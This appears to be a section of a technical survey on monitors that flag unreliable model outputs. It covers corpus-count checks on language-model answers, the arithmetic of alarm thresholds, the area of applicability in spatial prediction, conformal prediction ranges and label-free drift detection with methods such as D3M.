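An answer far from anything in the training corpus is suspicious only if people could have learned it solely from a record. Nobody can work out the name of the director Żuławski's mother by thinking, so someone has probably written the correct answer down near his name. Other answers can be worked out from the question, such as the product of 48,317 and 7,206, which is 348,172,302. A model can get this right even if no text has ever contained those three numbers together.

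Proofs are the extreme case. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that it was found with the language model Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it as correct after machine checks. The question was one of the most familiar in mathematics, but the proof was in no corpus.

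An answer can also be too close to the corpus. Zhang and colleagues found that very common answers were often wrong because the model was repeating a stock phrase. Among less common answers, the more common ones were more often right. A monitor that trusted answers more the more common they were would therefore make mistakes on the most common ones.

### Errors that a corpus count can flag

A corpus-based monitor is best suited to catching wrong answers about things the corpus rarely mentions and invented links between names. Its record is mixed even for invented facts. Min and colleagues examined 385 false sentences from questions their system had answered wrongly, and the check on pairs of names had flagged 190 of them (49%).

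In about 63% of the false sentences the check missed, the two names occurred together in the corpus, but the model had stated the wrong relation between them. For example, if a model gives the city where a composer died as the city of birth, many passages will contain both names. Min and colleagues tried a stricter check that also looks for the claim's wording in the corpus. It caught 77% to 81% of the false sentences but needed 39% to 51% more look-ups. They didn't report how many true sentences either check flagged. The number could be large for the stricter check, since many ordinary phrases never appear word for word in the corpus.

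Errors of reasoning about familiar things are even harder to catch. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracks how models learn to answer questions like the one about France and Brazil. Early in training, the models picked whichever country the corpus mentioned more often. Later they favoured the first or the last country in the question, and only some models then learned the comparison. The 1-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of OLMo-2 never did. In small models that Chan and colleagues trained themselves, accuracy stayed higher through the end of training when the correct country was also the more frequent one. France appears about 211 million times in OLMo-2's corpus and Brazil 67 million times, so a monitor that counts names in the corpus would flag neither. A correctness predictor could learn to expect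 such mistakes.

Corpus counts also cause false alarms. A search for "NYC" misses passages that say "New York City", and a corpus collected in 2024 contains no evidence about a company founded in 2025. Min and colleagues accept such alarms because an unnecessary look-up does little harm. They would be more harmful if the monitor withheld answers, because its user would lose correct answers about recent events and new discoveries.

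## From a score to an alarm

A monitor's score becomes useful once someone sets a limit beyond which an answer is stopped. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and the monitor flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It raises 160 real alarms and 980 false ones, so only 14% of its alarms are real. But only 40 of the 8,860 answers it lets through are wrong, which lowers the error rate from 2% to about 0.45%.

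Most of the alarms are false because right answers outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. If p is the model's error rate, t the share of wrong answers the monitor flags and f the share of right answers it flags, the share of alarms that are real is

p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

With the same monitor and a model that is wrong 20% of the time, 67% of the alarms would be real. So when a model improves, each alarm is less likely to be real, even if the monitor works as well as before.

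The monitor's value depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person checks each flagged answer and corrects any error, the user pays for 1,140 checks and avoids 160 errors, or about seven checks per error. Checking the other 8,860 answers would catch the last 40 errors, at about 222 checks each. The monitor is therefore the best option when an error costs between 7 and 222 times as much as a check. If an error costs less than that, it is cheaper to accept every answer, and if it costs more, it is cheaper to check every answer.

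If nobody can check the flagged answers, the user throws away 980 right answers to get rid of 160 wrong ones, or about six right answers for each wrong one. That may be worthwhile for drug doses but not for film recommendations.

### Where to put the limit

The simplest limits need no labels. *Graph Neural Networks vs. Traditional QSAR* sets its distance limit at the 95th percentile of the training set's distances, and *In Silico Identification of Anti-SARS-CoV-2 Medicinal Plants Using Cheminformatics and Machine Learning* uses the mean plus half a standard deviation. A percentile limit fixes the share of familiar inputs that set off the alarm, here about 5%, whether the model is wrong on 1% of those inputs or 40%.

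A developer with labelled answers can instead choose the loosest limit that keeps the error rate among accepted answers below a target. This controls the error rate that matters to the user, but it requires many labels because errors among accepted answers are rare. With 1,000 labelled answers, the monitor in the example would accept about 886, of which about four would be wrong. Four errors are compatible with a true error rate from about 0.1% to 1.2%. Even if none of the accepted answers are wrong, the developer needs about 600 of them to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%.

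### The area of applicability

Environmental scientists have combined the two approaches. They measure something, such as the number of plant species, at a few hundred places and train a model to predict it everywhere else from climate and satellite data. *Predicting into unknown space* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2021) proposed marking the "area of applicability" on the map, where the model's error should, on average, match the error measured in cross-validation.

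Their method first puts all the predictors on the same scale and multiplies each one by its importance to the model. Importance here means how much the model's error grows when someone shuffles that predictor's values. A difference in rainfall therefore counts for little if the model hardly uses rainfall. Anyone who can run the model on labelled examples can measure importance this way, so the monitor can stay external. For each place on the map, the method then computes

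dissimilarity = distance to the nearest training point / average distance between training points

In one simulated map of Europe, the weights ranged from 1.5 to 12. Weighting raised the correlation between dissimilarity and the size of the error from 0.62 to 0.71.

The limit comes from cross-validation, which holds out each part of the training data (a fold) in turn. For each training point, the method measures the dissimilarity to the nearest training point in a different fold. This shows how far the point was from the data the model had been trained on when it was tested on that point. The limit is the largest of these dissimilarities, excluding outliers. Meyer and Pebesma's 2020 preprint used the 95th percentile instead.

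They tested the published method on 972 simulated prediction tasks in which they knew the true value everywhere. On average, the error inside the area matched the cross-validation error, and the error outside was much larger. For the map of Europe, where the true values ran from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.07 inside and 0.44 outside, compared with 0.08 in cross-validation. But these simulations suit the method, because the predictors almost fully determined the simulated values, which left unfamiliar conditions as the main source of error. The preprint also points out that replacing a predictor with its logarithm would leave a random forest's predictions unchanged but could move the boundary a lot.

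The area can only be interpreted together with its estimated error. In a second example, Meyer and Pebesma placed 500 training points in 50 tight clusters. Random folds tested the model mostly on points with close neighbours in the training data, which gave an estimated error of 0.019 and a small area. Holding out whole clusters gave an estimated error of 0.036 and a much larger area. The true errors inside the two areas were 0.022 and 0.046, so a developer could honestly report either a small error over a small area or a larger error over a larger one.

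A user can also set the limit according to the error they are willing to accept. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) describes software that fits a curve of cross-validation error against dissimilarity, so the user can place the limit where the expected error reaches that level. But in the 972 simulations, error estimates of this kind accounted on average for only 21% of the variation in the true error inside the area. The boundary separated familiar places from unfamiliar ones better than the curve ranked the familiar places by error.

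In a recent follow-up, *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) tested what happens without a boundary. They simulated maps of forest biomass in the Amazon, with training points ranging from evenly scattered to confined to a different region from the one being mapped. In that last case, every kind of cross-validation they tried underestimated the error for the whole map, including a method that chooses its folds so that test points are about as far from the training points as the mapped locations are. Cross-validation can't reproduce conditions that occur nowhere in the data. The estimates came closer to the true error when the researchers counted only predictions inside the area of applicability.

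### High-error groups inside the boundary

An error estimate that is right on average across the whole area can still be wrong for much of it. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, counted how many training points lay within the dissimilarity limit of each place on a simulated map. Errors inside the area were above the cross-validation figure where this count was low and well below it where the count was high. When the training points were clustered, error estimates based on the count explained 71% of the variation in the true error, compared with 40% for estimates based on the nearest point alone.

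Chemists have found the same unevenness in the applicability domains of five published QSAR models. Three of the models predict activity at the androgen receptor, and two predict how easily compounds cross membranes. The predictions wrongly marked as reliable came overwhelmingly from the groups of compounds with the highest error rates. A decision tree can find such groups by splitting the compounds where the error rates differ most.

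For example, suppose a domain check accepts 1,000 predictions, of which 50 are wrong. The error rate could be 2% for 900 of the compounds and 32% for the other 100, which would then account for 32 of the 50 errors. A user with a compound from the smaller group would be told that the error rate is 5% when it is 32%. The developer could reject that group, or measure more compounds like it and retrain the model. But a search for high-error groups will always find some, even if the errors fell at random, so the developer should first confirm the group's error rate on new compounds.

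### Conformal prediction

The ranges that Jeliazkova and colleagues give for each molecule come from conformal prediction, which guarantees that they contain the true value with a chosen probability. The guarantee doesn't assume that error grows with distance. The labelled examples that the method uses, called the calibration set, must have played no part in training. The method works as follows:

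1. Choose the share of ranges, α, that may miss the true value.
2. Run the model on the n calibration examples and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new input, report the prediction plus or minus q.

Suppose the errors on nine calibration molecules are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.4, and α is 20%. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is the eighth error, 0.9. If the model predicts 2.0 for a new molecule, the range is 1.1 to 2.9.

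If the new molecule is the same kind of molecule as the nine others, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It takes one of the first eight places 80% of the time, and in those cases the range contains the true value. This guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the range will be wide. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 calibration examples. With only nine, the range would have to be based on the tenth-smallest error, which doesn't exist.

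So far every molecule gets a range of the same width. An adaptive version divides each calibration error by the expected error for that molecule, then multiplies q by the expected error for the new molecule. A monitor's distance score can serve as the estimate of expected error. If q is 1.5, a familiar molecule with an expected error of 0.2 gets a range of ±0.3, and an unfamiliar one with an expected error of 1.0 gets ±1.5. The alarm can then depend on the decision being made. For the soil model, a user could raise an alarm whenever the range includes the legal limit of 120 days.

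When the model predicts a category, the method returns the set of labels that the calibration data don't rule out. Sets with more than one label can be common. *Provenance-Associated Confounding in Cross-Collection Comparisons of Urease Inhibitors* covers five classification tasks on compounds that block an enzyme. At a target of 90%, between 19.7% and 57.1% of the sets contained both possible labels, so they always included the correct one but didn't help the user choose between them.

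Sets that contain both labels count as successes towards the coverage guarantee, even though they don't help the user choose between the labels. Suppose 50 of 100 sets contain both labels, the other 50 contain one, and coverage is exactly 90%. All 10 misses are then among the single-label sets, so a user who acts only on those would be wrong 20% of the time, twice the 10% they might expect.

The guarantee is also an average over molecules. Coverage can average 90% if it is 95% on the common nine-tenths of molecules and 45% on a rare tenth. Jeliazkova and colleagues checked for such a gap with the applicability index of VEGA, the software that supplied their models. The index rates each molecule from 0 to 1, partly by its similarity to the training data. With adaptive ranges and a 90% target, coverage was 88.8% for molecules with a low index and 99.2% for those with a high one. The gap is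 fairly small, but the figures include molecules the models were trained on, which probably makes coverage look better than it would be on new ones.

### When the calibration data no longer match

The counting argument fails if new molecules differ from the calibration molecules. If the errors in the example doubled, only four of the nine would be 0.9 or less, and coverage would fall from 80% to about 44%. The range would still be 1.1 to 2.9, so the user couldn't tell from it that coverage had fallen. An adaptive range would widen only if its error estimate also increased.

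This can easily happen in practice. When Jeliazkova and colleagues applied their method to about 500,000 chemicals from a US government inventory, half of the predictions had an applicability index below 0.5. Those predictions had wide ranges, averaging 47% of the range of values in the training data, which is a useful warning. But the researchers treated the true values as unknown, so this test can't show whether the ranges were wide enough.

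Morger, Svensson and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the calibration in toxicological in vitro models with conformal prediction*, looked for such changes in Tox21, a public collection of toxicity tests released in three parts. They compared the error rate that conformal prediction is meant to guarantee with the rate they observed, and found that the data had drifted between releases. One remedy they tried was to keep the model and replace only the calibration set with newer data. An outsider can do this for a closed model if someone has measured the right answers for recent inputs.

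Distance can help here too. The conformal models in *KnowTox*, a toxicity project, worked well in internal tests but did worse on a company's own compounds. Adjusting the scores using each compound's nearest neighbours brought the error rates closer to the guaranteed ones on both sets. This adjustment did not restore the guarantee, which still requires calibration data that resemble the new compounds.

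### Alarms on a stream of inputs

A monitor that judges single answers poorly can still detect a rise in a model's error rate. At a 2% error rate, the monitor from the start of this section flags about 114 of every 1,000 answers, give or take 10. If the error rate rises to 10%, it flags about 170, which is far outside the normal variation. Fewer than half of those 170 answers are wrong, so the monitor is still a poor guide to individual errors. But the higher count alone is a good reason to audit the model or stop using it.

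The difficulty is that the count can also rise when nothing is wrong, because a novelty measure also flags changes that the model handles well. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to separate harmful changes from harmless ones with a method called D3M, which measures disagreement:

1. The developer trains a classifier with a special last layer. For each input, this layer produces a distribution over the scores of the possible labels, which reflects how firmly the training data settle the answer.
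2. The developer takes a batch of familiar inputs that were not used in training and draws many alternative sets of answers from these distributions. For each set, D3M computes the share of inputs on which it differs from the model's main answers, and keeps the largest share. Repeating this for many batches shows what is normal.
3. In use, D3M computes the same number for each new batch and raises an alarm if it is higher than, say, 90% of the normal values.

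Suppose a hospital starts to admit more patients whose records look unusual but whose prognosis is clear. The alternative answers still agree, so D3M raises no alarm, though a distance measure might. If the training data instead left the new patients' prognosis open, the alternative answers diverge. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the change, D3M detects harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones. The assumptions are needed because no method without labels can detect every failure. For example, if a new treatment saves patients who would previously have died, their records and the level of disagreement stay the same, but the model's predictions become wrong.

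The researchers tested D3M on both harmless and harmful changes in hospital data, using a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. They first trained the model on data from before 2018 and ran it on later half-years, where its performance hardly dropped. D3M raised few alarms, while the methods they compared it with raised more. Then they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, which clearly hurt performance. D3M detected this, but so did the other methods, so its advantage was that it raised fewer alarms when the change was harmless.

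They also measured how often each method detected a shift known to be harmful. The table gives results for batches of 50 inputs. Detectron is an earlier method based on disagreement, and the last row is a distance measure. The photographs come from a newly collected version of CIFAR-10 that differs only subtly from the original.

| Method | Heart patients from other hospitals | New photographs | Tissue images from other hospitals |
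|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 66% | 4% | 89% |

The difference is clearest with the photographs. They looked so much like the training data that the distance measure detected almost nothing, but the alternative answers still diverged. With batches of only 10 inputs, D3M's detection rates fell to 38%, 40% and 89%. D3M's detection rate also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for batches of 50 heart patients.

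The limit in these tests allows an alarm on 10% of normal batches, so a hospital that checked one batch a day would get about three false alarms a month. Larger batches make real changes easier to detect at the same false alarm rate, but they delay the warning.

Once the model is in use, D3M needs neither labels nor the training data, while Detectron needs the training data for as long as it runs. This difference matters where privacy rules forbid a hospital to keep old patient records. But D3M relies on the model's internal features and on a last layer that the developer has to build in from the start, so it is not an external monitor, and a customer can't add it to a closed model. An outsider with labelled data could train several separate models and track how much they disagree from batch to batch, much as Grewal and colleagues did for single driving scenes. Nguyen and colleagues did not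 test that version, and it might respond to shifts that affect the outsider's models but not the one in use.
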